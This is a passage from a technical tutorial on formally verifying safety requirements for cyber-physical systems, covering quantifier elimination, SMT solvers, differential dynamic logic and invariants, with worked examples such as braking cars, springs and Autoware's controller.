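| b = 2 | 2 | x² + 2x + 1 | −1 | no, it is 0 at x = −1 |
| b > 2 | 3 | x² + 3x + 1 | about −2.62 and −0.38 | no, it is −1 at x = −1 |

The roots divide the x-lines above the samples into five, three, one, three and five cells, for a total of 17 in the whole plane. The decomposition is called "cylindrical" because these cells stand in columns above the cells of the b-line. Nalbach and Ábrahám (2025) explain in *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination* that the columns make quantifiers manageable. "For every x" requires the formula to be true in every cell of a column, and "there is an x" requires one true cell. Only the middle column passes the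 "for every x" test, so the requirement is equivalent to −2 < b ∧ b < 2.

In *Real World Verification*, Platzer, Quesel and Rümmer give the condition for ax² + bx + c = 0 to have a real solution when a may be zero: (a ≠ 0 ∧ b² − 4ac ≥ 0) ∨ (a = 0 ∧ (b = 0 → c = 0)). The first half is the familiar school rule. The second half covers a = 0, where the equation is not quadratic, and people who eliminate a quantifier by hand easily forget it.

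### The braking distance

The same method recovers the stopping condition from the braking requirement. If g = m − x is the gap between the car and the obstacle, the car stays behind the obstacle if g − vt + bt²/2 ≥ 0 for every t from 0 until the car stops at t = v/b.

With a speed of 20 m/s and a braking rate of 5 m/s², t runs from 0 to 4 and the polynomial is g − 20t + 2.5t². Its discriminant in t is 400 − 10g, which is zero at g = 40. The ends of the time range add two more projection polynomials, g at t = 0 and g − 40 at t = 4. The roots of these polynomials split the g-line at 0 and 40. For sample gaps of −10, 0 and 20 metres, the polynomial is negative at some time in the range. Its lowest value is 0 for a gap of 40 metres and 10 for a gap of 50 metres. The requirement therefore holds exactly when the gap is at least 40 metres.

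With v and b left as variables, the discriminant is v² − 2bg, and the condition becomes

v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

This condition is the distance assumption in the original braking sentence, so that sentence is true. Because the condition is exact, no weaker assumption would make the sentence true. The condition also contains no time variable, so a controller can evaluate it with a few multiplications each time it reads its sensors.

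### What it costs

Tarski's method was impractical. According to *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (2025), no finite tower of exponents bounds the method's running time. Collins's method has a running time that is doubly exponential in the number of variables. A doubly exponential function such as 2^(2^n) is 256 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4 and more than 4 billion for n = 5.

Projection causes much of this growth. *More is Less* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the worst-case degree of a resultant in terms of its two input polynomials. By this formula, two polynomials of degree 2 in every variable can produce one of degree 8, two of degree 8 can produce one of degree 128, and the next round can reach 32,768. The number of polynomials also grows, and each of their roots may become a cell boundary.

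No quantifier elimination algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth in general. James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved in 1988 that for some short formulas, every quantifier-free equivalent is enormous. Christopher Brown and Davenport gave a simpler proof in 2007 using input formulas that contain only linear polynomials.

An example shows how a short formula can describe so much. Start with a rule that doubles x if x is at most 1/2 and otherwise turns it into 2 − 2x. Exactly two values of x reach 1/2 in one step, four reach it in two steps, and 2^k reach it in k steps. Now let φ(x, y) be a formula for "the rule takes x to y in k steps". The formula

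∃z ∀u ∀w ( (u = x ∧ w = z) ∨ (u = z ∧ w = y) → φ(u, w) )

means that x reaches some z in k steps and z reaches y in another k. It contains φ only once, so the number of steps doubles while the length grows by a fixed amount. Five such doublings give 32 steps, and more than 4 billion separate values of x then reach 1/2. A formula without quantifiers can isolate that many points only if its polynomials have at least that many roots between them. One further doubling squares the number.

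Each doubling adds an alternation between "there exists" and "for every". Most safety requirements have no such alternation. The braking sentence uses only "for every", and its negation, "some state satisfies the assumptions and violates the bound", uses only "there exists". John Canny showed in 1988 that an algorithm can decide purely existential sentences in polynomial space, meaning that the memory it needs grows no faster than a power of the sentence's length. The running time may still be exponential. Practical tools do not achieve Canny's memory bound. CAD, the only complete algorithm in practical use according to Nalbach and Ábrahám, is still doubly exponential in the worst case. The room requirement is harder to decide because it alternates: "for every disturbance there is an action".

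Linear formulas without quantifier alternations take much less computation to decide. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a list of linear inequalities has a common solution (linear programming). Adding "or" makes the problem NP-complete, like satisfiability in propositional logic, for which solvers routinely handle very large inputs. *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) compares solvers on linear problems. On a group of small instances, Yices2 took between 0.005 and 0.016 seconds, and Z3 took less than 0.05 seconds. It is therefore worth keeping a specification linear, even at some loss of precision.

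### Choosing a tool

| Method | Suitable formulas | Result | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete elimination by CAD | all of real arithmetic | a truth value, or a condition on the free variables | number of variables |
| Satisfiability solvers | mainly existential | a solution, or "unsatisfiable" | high degrees, many products of variables |
| Interval methods | variables with finite ranges | a proof, or a small region left undecided | bounds with no slack |
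| Sum-of-squares certificates | "for every" only | an identity that anyone can check | finding the identity |

**Complete elimination.** Nalbach and Ábrahám list QEPCAD B, Redlog, Mathematica and Maple as tools that offer CAD or a variant of it. An engineer who wants a tool to produce a condition such as v² ≤ 2b(m − x) needs one of these, because most other tools return only yes or no.

**Satisfiability solvers.** Z3, cvc5, Yices2 and SMT-RAT are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. They combine a search over a formula's logical structure (its "and", "or" and "not") with a procedure for the arithmetic. To check a safety requirement, the user enters its negation. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no violation exists. Any solution it returns is a counterexample to the requirement.

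Several of these solvers avoid building the full decomposition by trying values and working out why they fail. Promies and colleagues illustrate this with the condition x₁² + x₂² − 1 < 0. If the solver tries x₁ = 2, then x₂² would have to be less than −3, which is impossible. The solver applies a CAD step around that value, finds that every x₁ above 1 fails for the same reason, and rules them all out. This approach, called NLSAT, is often much faster than CAD because a few such excluded regions may cover the whole space.

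SMT-COMP, a yearly solver competition, gave each solver 20 minutes per problem in August 2025. Yices2 solved 539 of the 541 linear problems in SMT-COMP's *QF_UFLRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), and cvc5 solved 538. The corresponding polynomial division, SMT-COMP's *QF_UFNRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), had only 48 problems, of which Yices2 solved 47 and cvc5 solved 37. Both divisions also allow unspecified functions in the formulas. SMT-COMP's *qf nra model validation* (2025) had a larger set of polynomial problems without such functions, and solvers had to return values for the variables. SMT-RAT did so for 2,090 of 2,777 problems and cvc5 for 2,017.

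These rates are a weak guide to how a solver will do on a particular controller, since benchmark sets contain many easy problems and near-copies. Brix, Walczak and colleagues (2026), in *Using GPUs And LLMs Can Be Satisfying for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic Problems*, tested two harder families of problems with a 10-minute limit. In the first, the solver must find points on a sphere that are all at least a distance of 1 apart. In the second, which comes from biology, it must find a root of a single long polynomial with high powers. Z3 found solutions for 34 of the 45 sphere problems and cvc5 for 16. On 120 of the biology problems, Z3 found one solution and cvc5 none.

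Their own program, GANRA, found 40 and 57. It turns the formula into a function that is at most zero at every solution, then runs gradient descent from 10,000 random starting points at once on a graphics processor. For the biology problems, it looks for one point where the polynomial is negative and another where it is positive, since a root must lie between them. GANRA can find a counterexample to a safety requirement but cannot prove that none exists.

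**Interval methods** compute with ranges instead of single numbers. The tank pressure 6 + t − t²/4 has to stay below 8 for t between 0 and 4. Over the whole range, t adds at most 4 and t²/4 subtracts at least 0, so the pressure is at most 10. This bound is too loose to prove that the pressure stays below 8, but splitting the time range gives tighter ones. On the pieces from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 2.5, 2.5 to 3 and 3 to 4, the upper bounds are 7, 7.75, 7.5, about 7.44 and 7.75. All five are below 8, which proves the property.

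The true maximum is 7, at t = 2. If the requirement were "at most 7", this procedure would never finish, because any piece that starts at t = 2 has a computed bound slightly above 7. Interval methods need some slack between the behaviour and the limit. Delta-decision procedures therefore include a chosen tolerance in the question. The number of pieces is also a difficulty, since dividing each of eight variables into ten pieces makes 100 million boxes.

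**Sum-of-squares certificates.** A square is never negative, so rewriting a polynomial as a sum of squares proves that it is never negative either. The hand proof for the tank was of this type. The braking requirement has a similar certificate:

2b(m − x − vt + bt²/2) = (2b(m − x) − v²) + (bt − v)².

A reader can confirm the identity by hand, without trusting any solver, by multiplying out both sides. The first bracket on the right is nonnegative by the distance assumption, and the second term is a square. Since b is positive, the distance left to the obstacle is never negative.

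Many polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, so the general method also uses products of the assumptions. Platzer and colleagues prove that x ≥ y and z ≥ 0 imply xz ≥ yz. Suppose the conclusion is false. Then yz − xz is positive, so some number c satisfies (yz − xz)c² = 1. The certificate is the identity

c²(x − y)z + ((yz − xz)c² − 1) + 1 = 0.

The assumptions make the first term at least 0 and the second exactly 0, so the sum is at least 1 and cannot be 0. Gilbert Stengle proved in 1974 that every true "for every" statement of real arithmetic has a certificate of this general form. The known bounds on its degree are at least triply exponential, so tools try small degrees first and then raise the limit. They search with semidefinite programming, a numerical optimisation method, and must then turn approximate decimals into exact fractions. This conversion tends to fail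 when the requirement has no slack.

### Trusting the answer

An SMT solver's "satisfiable" answer is easier to check than its "unsatisfiable" answer. "Satisfiable" comes with values that a short program can put into the formula. Brix and colleagues rely on this check in GANRA. They had a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, write part of the code, and errors in that part cannot lead to a wrong answer because GANRA checks every candidate solution before reporting it. "Unsatisfiable", the answer that a safety proof needs, is a claim about infinitely many points. Without a certificate, accepting it means trusting the whole solver.

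Solvers are large programs, and they contain mistakes. In SMT-COMP's 2018 *QF_NRA (Main Track)*, one of the six entrants, a version of SMT-RAT, had a non-zero error score, which means it returned at least one wrong answer. The leading solvers in the 2025 divisions had no errors. Scharager and colleagues compared Redlog, Z3, the Wolfram Engine and SMT-RAT with their own verified program on 378 problems and found inconsistencies in some of the tools.

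Many proof systems nevertheless accept a solver's answer without checking it. Gunasekera and colleagues call Z3 a "trusted external oracle" in their tool for TLA+. Their proof about the weight on a spring is therefore only as reliable as Z3's answers on those two formulas. For a small polynomial problem, the risk of an error is low, and checking the answer with a second, unrelated solver would lower it further. A regulator could reasonably ask for stronger evidence for a certified braking system.

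Platzer and colleagues distinguish three levels of confidence: an unverified outside program, an outside program whose certificates a trusted checker confirms, and reasoning carried out entirely inside a proof system. The second level is often the best tradeoff, because the search can use any amount of unverified code and only the checker has to be correct. *MechGeo* (2026) applies this approach to geometry. To show that a polynomial q is zero whenever p₁, …, pₙ are zero, an ordinary algebra program looks for multipliers c₁, …, cₙ such that q = c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ. Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core, then checks this identity. A separate verifier also rejects any proof whose statement differs from the one the user entered. *Lean-SMT* (2025) connects Lean to SMT solvers so that users can pass proof goals to them.

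CAD does not fit this pattern well, because no short identity sums up a decomposition into thousands of cells. A proof-producing procedure instead writes out a proof of each answer as it runs, and a checker verifies each line. One such procedure for real quantifier elimination exists in the proof assistant HOL Light. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (Platzer and Qian, 2025) uses the existence of such procedures to obtain proofs for formulas with functions like sine, up to a chosen tolerance. A formally verified procedure has been proved correct for every input, so individual runs need no separate proof. Scharager and colleagues verified virtual substitution for linear and quadratic polynomials in the proof assistant Isabelle. Both kinds of procedure are usually slower than Mathematica or Z3 or handle fewer kinds of formula, so it is sensible to explore with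 the fast tools and repeat the final check with a verified one.

### When a solver times out

A time-out is not evidence for or against the requirement. The first version of a requirement is often false, so the quickest first step is to search for counterexamples. Random testing or a program like GANRA may find in seconds a violation that a complete solver would need hours to find.

If no counterexample turns up, the next step is to reduce the number of variables. In the braking sentence, x and m appear only as the difference m − x, so a single variable g can replace that difference. Given an equation such as T₁ = 0.9T₀ + 2, the user can replace T₁ with the right-hand side everywhere. The user can also replace quantities that never change in the actual system with their numerical values, but the proof then covers only those values.

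The order in which CAD removes the variables can matter even more. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) notes that the order must respect the quantifiers, but the quantifiers rarely determine it completely. Where several variables share the same kind of quantifier, as in the braking sentence, the user may choose any order among them. Brown and Davenport constructed problems for which one order gives a constant number of cells and another gives a doubly exponential number. Running several orders in parallel is a simple precaution.

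Trying another solver can also help, because solvers have different strengths. Z3 solved twice as many of the sphere problems as cvc5, but cvc5 does better on other sets. Promies and colleagues found that even versions of one solver with slightly different settings succeeded on different problems. Splitting the requirement into cases, such as low and high speeds, gives each run a smaller region to cover, and the proofs together cover the whole range.

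The last resort is to prove a stronger but simpler condition. Suppose the car never exceeds 30 m/s and always brakes at 5 m/s². Then v² is at most 30v, so the linear condition 30v ≤ 10g guarantees the quadratic one. A linear arithmetic solver can handle it even inside a large model. At 20 m/s, however, the linear condition requires a gap of 60 metres where 40 would be enough, so the car has to start braking 20 metres earlier than necessary.

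## Proving a bound on a system that changes over time

The braking requirement covered a single stop, but a real controller repeatedly decides whether to accelerate or brake, for a length of time that isn't known in advance. Unrolling covers only a fixed number of decisions. A proof for any number of them needs an invariant, a condition that each decision and the motion after it must preserve. Checking an invariant means checking a few formulas of real arithmetic, however long the system runs.

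### A language for controllers and physics

Hybrid systems mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. In *Differential Dynamic Logics*, Platzer (2008) introduced differential dynamic logic, or dL, for proving facts about these systems and applied it to train control and aircraft collision avoidance. dL extends real arithmetic with a small programming language whose programs can contain differential equations. Researchers have used its current theorem prover, KeYmaera X, on an aircraft collision avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration and a train control model from the Federal Railroad Administration.

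In a survey of the logic, Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, models a car approaching a stoplight at position m with this program:

( ( (?χ; a := A) ∪ a := −b ); t := 0; { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε } )*

The controller either accelerates at rate A, which it may do only if condition χ is true, or brakes at rate b. A clock t then starts at 0, and as the car moves, its position x changes at rate v, its speed v at rate a, and the clock at rate 1. The star means that this cycle repeats any number of times.

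The program does not specify which option the controller takes when both are available. A proof has to cover both options, so it applies to every controller that accelerates only when χ is true, whether that controller is a few lines of code, a neural network or a human driver.

The part after the & sign is the evolution domain, the region in which the equations apply. Here v ≥ 0 means braking never pushes the car backwards, and t ≤ ε means the controller runs again after at most ε seconds. Platzer remarks that systems are rarely safe without this limit on reaction time. An evolution domain needs careful reading because the model contains no behaviour outside it.

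If α is a program, the formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. The motion may stop at any moment, so "after every run" includes every moment along the way. With "car" for the program above, the safety claim is

v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 → [car] x ≤ m.

A prover takes such a formula apart piece by piece, using one rule for each construct of the language.

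| Program | Meaning | When [program]P is true |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | give x the value of e | P is true with e in place of x |
| ?Q | continue only if Q is true | Q implies P |
| α; β | run α, then β | [α][β]P is true |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β | [α]P and [β]P are both true |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | follow the equation for any length of time inside Q | P is true at every moment the solution can reach without leaving Q |
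| α* | run α any number of times | P is true now and after any number of runs |

Platzer (2024), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*, carries out this reduction for a car that chooses one of two gears and then keeps it. The rule for choice splits the claim in two, the rule for assignment puts the chosen acceleration into the equations, and the solution of the equations replaces the motion. The braking half becomes "for every t ≥ 0, x + vt − bt²/2 ≤ m", an ordinary formula that quantifier elimination can decide. The star is the only operator that cannot be reduced this way, because its rule refers to infinitely many possible numbers of runs.

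### Any number of control cycles

To prove [α*]P, someone has to supply an invariant J that meets three conditions:

- **Start:** the assumptions imply J.
- **Step:** if J is true before one run of α, it is true after that run.
- **Safety:** J implies P.

J is then true after one cycle, therefore after two, and so on without end, and P is true whenever J is.

The bound x ≤ m does not work as its own invariant. A car 1 metre before the stoplight at 20 m/s satisfies it, but even with the brakes on at 5 m/s² the car is past the light a tenth of a second later. The invariant has to be stronger than the requirement, so that it excludes states from which a violation can no longer be avoided. For the car, J is

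v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x),

which means that the car can still stop in time. The start condition is immediate, because J is among the assumptions. Safety takes one line: v² is never negative, so 2b(m − x) is at least 0, and since b is positive, x ≤ m. The evolution domain takes care of v ≥ 0.

The step condition has one case for each option. After t seconds of braking, the speed is v − bt and the position is x + vt − bt²/2, so J requires

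(v − bt)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vt + bt²/2).

Multiplying out shows that braking for time t adds −2bvt + b²t² to both sides of v² ≤ 2b(m − x), so braking preserves J.

After t seconds of acceleration, the speed is v + At and the position is x + vt + At²/2. Putting these into J and collecting terms gives

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(At² + 2vt).

The right-hand side grows with t, so the worst moment is the end of the cycle, at t = ε. The controller may therefore accelerate if the inequality is true for t = ε, and this is the condition χ. Dividing by 2b turns it into a distance:

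m − x ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With a speed of 20 m/s, a braking rate of 5 m/s², an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the required distance is 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or 42.8 metres. If the car accelerates at exactly that distance, it covers 2.01 metres in the next 0.1 seconds and reaches 20.2 m/s. It then has 40.8 metres left, which is also its new stopping distance, so the controller has to brake. A reaction time of 0.5 seconds raises the required distance to 54.35 metres. Unrolling gave the same figure for one phase of acceleration and one of braking, but the invariant extends it to any number of phases in any order.

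Because the proof leaves all the parameters as letters, it covers every car, whatever its brakes, engine and processor. An engineer can also calculate how much more road a car needs if its processor is slower. In this example, a car whose processor takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 needs 11.5 metres more.

A safety formula can be true even when the controller it describes is useless. The 2012 survey prints χ with x − m where the derivation gives m − x. Before the stoplight, x − m is negative or zero, so the printed condition is false whenever A > 0, and the controller can only brake. The safety formula is still true because a car that never accelerates stays behind the light. To rule out such a controller, a writer can add a formula that uses ⟨ ⟩ to require, for example, that some run takes the car past any given point if the stoplight is far enough ahead. Platzer states a similar property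 for the car.

Invariants of this type also appear in industrial designs. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) used KeYmaera X to verify several variants of the decision and control module of an in-lane automated driving feature. Their invariant is that the remaining distance is at least the minimal safe distance.

### Equations without a usable solution

The proof for the car relied on a polynomial solution of its equations. Most differential equations have no solution that anyone can write down as a formula, and many others have solutions with exponentials or sines, which take the resulting formula out of real arithmetic. Platzer's *Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives a damped oscillator as an example:

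x′ = y, y′ = −4x − 0.8y.

These equations describe a weight on a spring with some friction, where x is the displacement and y the velocity. The solution combines a decaying exponential with sine and cosine. Suppose the weight starts at rest at x = 1, and x must stay between −1 and 1 forever.

Consider the quantity E = 4x² + y², which is proportional to the energy of the weight and spring. By the chain rule, its rate of change is 8x times the rate of x plus 2y times the rate of y:

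8x·y + 2y·(−4x − 0.8y) = −1.6y².

This derivative is never positive, so E never rises. E starts at 4, so it stays at or below 4. Since y² is at least 0, 4x² is at most 4, and x stays between −1 and 1. The proof doesn't require solving the differential equations. The only fact about the motion that must be checked is that −1.6y² ≤ 0 for every x and y, which is a problem in real arithmetic.

The condition E ≤ 4 is a differential invariant, the continuous counterpart of a loop invariant. It is true at the start, and the system's equations never make E increase.

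Comparing rates works even when the model contains an unknown function, so that its equations cannot be solved. In the car model of *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the braking distance depends on an unknown quantity f(x) that changes by at most k per metre of road. The controller keeps an upper estimate y of f(x) and increases it at the rate kv, where v is the car's speed. To show that y stays at or above f(x), the proof compares their rates of change. f(x) changes at the rate v·f′(x), which is at most kv because v is not negative.

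Loop invariants and differential invariants combine easily. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) illustrates dL with a particle that circles the origin while a controller repeatedly picks any number u ≤ 0. The equations are x′ = ux + y and y′ = −x + uy. The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at the rate 2u(x² + y²), which is never positive because u ≤ 0. A particle that starts at x = 1, y = 0 therefore stays within distance 1 of the origin, whatever values the controller picks.

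In 2004, Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced a closely related object, the barrier certificate, for proving that a system that starts in one region never enters an unsafe one. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most 0 in every starting state, is above 0 in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system cannot reach an unsafe state from any starting state.

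Suppose the spring starts with x and y both between −1 and 1, and every state with x ≥ 1.5 is unsafe. The function B = 4x² + y² − 6 is a barrier certificate. In the starting region, 4x² + y² is at most 5, so B is at most −1. In the unsafe region, 4x² is at least 9, so B is at least 3. The rate of change of B is again −1.6y². Any constant c with 5 ≤ c < 9 could replace the 6, and this slack helps numerical search methods.

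A system can enter the unsafe region only by crossing the boundary B = 0. Checking the rate of change of B only on this boundary is enough if B strictly decreases there, but not if the rate is exactly 0. For example, let x′ = 1, start at x = 0, and let B = x². The rate of change of B is 2x, which is 0 on the boundary, but x immediately moves away from 0 and B becomes positive. The second derivative of B is 2, so B increases even though its first derivative is initially 0.

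André Platzer and Yong Kiam Tan used repeated derivatives to build a complete test for whether polynomial differential equations preserve a given condition. Only finitely many derivatives of a polynomial can matter, and a program can compute how many. The test therefore reduces to a formula of real arithmetic, which an algorithm can decide. As Platzer states the result in his 2024 survey, dL can prove every true invariance claim about these equations and disprove every false one, as long as real arithmetic can express the condition and the evolution domain.

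The test can require a lot of computation. According to Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations*, the number of derivatives can be doubly exponential in the number of variables, and checking the resulting formulas takes the further computation that real arithmetic usually requires. Linear equations require much less. If the condition is also linear, the test needs at most as many derivatives as there are variables, and all the formulas to check are in linear real arithmetic.

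The theorem also tests only whether a condition is an invariant, not whether a system is safe. The test correctly rejects x ≤ 1 for the spring, because a weight at x = 1 with a velocity of 1 goes beyond it. But a weight released at rest from x = 1 never exceeds that bound. To prove this with the test, someone first has to find the stronger condition E ≤ 4. Reachability for hybrid systems is undecidable, so no method of searching for such conditions always succeeds.

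Some simple physics does not fit dL's equations. *A Deductive Refinement Calculus for Differential-Algebraic Programs* (Hellwig, Qian and Platzer, 2026) gives the friction model mv′ = −c|v| as an example that earlier deductive methods could not handle, and extends the logic to cover it.

### Finding a candidate

Engineers often already know a good invariant. The designer of a braking controller will think of the stopping distance, and a physicist studying a spring will try its energy. When nobody has a candidate, there are several ways to search for one.

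**Templates.** The user fixes the form of the invariant and leaves its coefficients open. For the spring, a natural template is B = px² + qxy + ry². Its rate of change is

−4q·x² + (2p − 0.8q − 8r)·xy + (q − 1.6r)·y².

Setting q = 0 removes the first term, and setting p = 4r removes the second. The remaining term is −1.6r·y², so choosing r = 1 gives 4x² + y² again. The search reduces to solving a small set of equations for the coefficients.

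Template searches can find invariants that people overlook. *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (2019) compares two cars with constant accelerations a₁ and a₂, where a₁ is larger, and aims to prove that the first car is faster once both have covered the same distance. Comparing the rates at which the two speeds change does not yield a proof. A template search found that a₁ times the increase in v₂² always equals a₂ times the increase in v₁². The paper gives no intuitive explanation, but this follows from the school formula v² = v₀² + 2as, because each squared speed grows by twice the acceleration times the distance, and both cars cover the same distance.

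With higher degrees and more variables, solving for B's coefficients by hand is impractical. Sum-of-squares optimisation can instead search for coefficients that allow sums of squares to prove three expressions nonnegative: B minus a small constant on the unsafe region, −B on the starting region, and the negative of B's rate of change. For the spring, the negative of the rate is 1.6y², which is already a square.

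Rounding can invalidate this proof, as it can with other sum-of-squares certificates. Suppose the optimiser returned 3.999x² + y² instead of 4x² + y². The rate of change would be −0.002xy − 1.6y², which is positive at x = 1, y = −0.001, so the proof would fail. The candidate 4.32x² + 0.8xy + y² is more robust because its rate of change, −3.2x² − 0.8y², stays negative away from the origin even if the coefficients change by a thousandth. However, it gives a slightly weaker bound, limiting x to about 1.02 instead of 1.

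**Learning from counterexamples.** One program proposes a candidate that fits a set of sample states, often by training a small neural network, and a solver looks for a state where the candidate fails. Each such state is added to the samples, and the process repeats. Suppose the learner can propose only candidates of the form px² + y² for the spring and starts with p = 1. The solver can return x = 0.6, y = −0.8, where the candidate increases at a rate of about 1.86. This state rules out every p below about 2.93. A next guess of 3 fails at a different state. Only p = 4 works in this family, so a learner that picks any value consistent with the samples may approach 4 forever without reaching it. A richer family with a range of valid candidates makes success more likely, but more complicated candidates are harder for the solver to check.

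A language model can generate a candidate invariant, written as a formula, from a controller's code and equations. This candidate needs the same check as any other.

A wrong candidate only wastes time, because the prover checks all three conditions from scratch. An invariant that is always false passes the step and safety conditions but fails the start condition, and one that is always true fails the safety condition. The search method therefore doesn't need to be trusted, provided that it can't change the program, the assumptions or the requirement. Users must still trust KeYmaera X's core and the external program that answers its real-arithmetic questions, often the Wolfram Engine. A failed candidate is not evidence that the system is unsafe.

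Published candidates need this check too. Platzer reports that proofs in dL exposed several mistakes in published Lyapunov functions, which establish stability and are closely related to barrier certificates.

Numerical simulation can also supply candidates. A simulator computes an approximate path, and the proof must show that the true path stays close to it. Qian and Platzer show that for linear equations over a limited time, every sufficiently accurate approximation has such a proof, whatever program produced it. In their example, KeYmaera X certifies a computed path over two units of time with an error of about 0.004. Such results hold only up to the time limit, so they complement invariants but cannot replace them.

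### The Autoware controller

Autoware is an open-source platform for autonomous driving, used in research and on real roads. Its planning software outputs a path as a series of waypoints, each with a position and a speed, and its controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow them. Ishii proved two properties of a simplified model of this controller in KeYmaera X, then compared the model with recordings of the actual software running in simulation.

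A faithful model contains sines and cosines of the vehicle's heading, which make proofs difficult. Ishii adapted a model of a ground robot that measures everything from the vehicle instead. The waypoint lies x metres ahead and y metres to the left, k is the curvature of the vehicle's path, and

x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a.

The trigonometry has disappeared. So has Autoware's control law, because the program may choose any curvature and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions.

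One of these conditions is that the waypoint lies close to the arc the vehicle is driving along. With a margin of δ metres, the condition is |k(x² + y² − δ²)/2 − y| < δ. While the curvature k is constant, k(x² + y²)/2 changes at the rate −kvx and −y changes at the rate kvx. These rates cancel, so the expression inside the absolute value stays constant and the condition continues to hold as the vehicle moves. Once Ishii had split the proof into enough cases, KeYmaera X could prove most parts of the invariant automatically by comparing rates in this way.

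The safety theorem states that the vehicle always stays within the margin around the arc, and that its speed is in the intended range whenever it is within δ of the waypoint. A second theorem, of the ⟨ ⟩ kind, covers every state the model can reach in which the vehicle is moving and the waypoint is ahead. From each of these states, some sequence of accelerations brings the vehicle to within δ of the waypoint at an intended speed, if no other waypoint changes the steering in the meantime.

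Both theorems assume three things about the commands: each control cycle has a maximum length, accelerations stay within fixed limits, and there is always enough road left to reach the intended speed. Ishii did not prove that Autoware's code meets these conditions. Checking them on recorded drives, a form of runtime monitoring, showed how often the code met them.

The recordings came from 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, driven in a simple simulator and in a more detailed one. Ishii cut them into segments, each ending when the vehicle reached or passed its first target waypoint. With a margin of 0.2 metres and a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s, the vehicle met all the assumptions and reached the waypoint in 83.9% of segments in the simple simulator and 77.3% in the detailed one. No segment that met the assumptions missed its waypoint at any setting. At least one assumption failed in each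 of the remaining segments, so the theorems do not apply to them. The figures exclude 7 routes in one simulator and 19 in the other because planning or control failures left no log.

The model contains no other vehicles or pedestrians. The theorems are about following a path accurately, and Ishii lists collision avoidance as future work.

### An oven, two tanks and a boiler

*RDFdL* (Li, Kubelka and colleagues, 2026) connects KeYmaera X to knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between named things, such as which technician looks after which oven. An engineer enters a device's operating modes, its differential equations, and ranges such as "below 180 degrees with the heater on". The software then checks each proposed transition between ranges or modes and adds it to the graph only if KeYmaera X verifies it. Li and colleagues tried the software on an oven with a thermostat,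 a pair of water tanks, a steam boiler and a yogurt production line, and it verified all 30 proposed transitions.

With the heater on, the oven's temperature follows T′ = 0.605 − 0.0025(T − 20). One proposed transition goes from below 180 degrees to between 180 and 200. To verify it, the software submits the opposite claim to KeYmaera X, that an oven starting below 180 stays below 180. KeYmaera X refutes this with a counterexample. For instance, an oven at 179 degrees passes 180 after about 4.85 units of time. The refutation shows that the transition is possible from at least one state in the starting range, but not that it is possible from all of them.

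Li and colleagues also conclude that every verified path through the graph keeps the oven at or below 200 degrees. This follows from how they wrote the model. They included the bound T ≤ 200 in the evolution domain for heating, so the modelled temperature can't exceed 200 degrees, whatever the thermostat does. The cruise-control model whose equations stopped at the set speed had the same fault. Without the bound, the modelled oven would heat towards 262 degrees, going from 180 to 200 in about 112 units of time. The proof does not show that the thermostat switches the heater off before the oven reaches 200 degrees.

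The method used for the braking car would give a real guarantee. It moves the bound out of the evolution domain and gives the thermostat a reaction time of, say, 10 units. At 20 degrees or more, the heater raises the temperature by at most 0.605 degrees per unit of time, so the oven warms by at most 6.05 degrees between measurements. If the thermostat permits heating only at 193.95 degrees or below, and the oven cools whenever the heater is off, then T ≤ 200 is an invariant for any number of cycles.

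In the tank model, water flows from an upper tank with level h₁ to a lower one with level h₂. The upper level changes at the rate −k√(h₁ − h₂ + 1) and the lower level at the opposite rate, with k = 0.0417. The square roots make the arithmetic harder than in the other cases, but KeYmaera X still settled all 36 formulas. The two rates add up to 0, so the sum of the levels is a differential invariant, and proving it requires no arithmetic with roots.

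When the prover reaches no verdict, the software leaves the transition out of the graph. A missing transition may therefore be impossible or merely unproved, and someone who queries the graph cannot tell which.

Li and colleagues ran a standard simulation model of the boiler and fitted two linear equations to the recorded steam temperature and pressure, rather than deriving the equations from physics. The four verified transitions between pressure ranges and modes are therefore proven only for the fitted equations. Extending the proof to the simulated boiler would require adding the fitting error to the equations as a disturbance with a proven limit, and extending it to a real boiler would require measurements from that boiler.

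## Checking neural networks built from piecewise-linear parts

The stoplight proof covers every controller, including a neural network, that accelerates only when the condition χ is true. Someone still has to show that a particular network meets this requirement. If the network is built from piecewise-linear parts, as many are, a solver can check the requirement for every state the network might face, whereas tests can cover only finitely many. The solver can do this because the trained network can be written as a formula of linear real arithmetic.

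### From a network to a formula

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It is the only non-linear operation in a ReLU network. The weights are fixed rational numbers once training ends, so the network never multiplies one variable by another.

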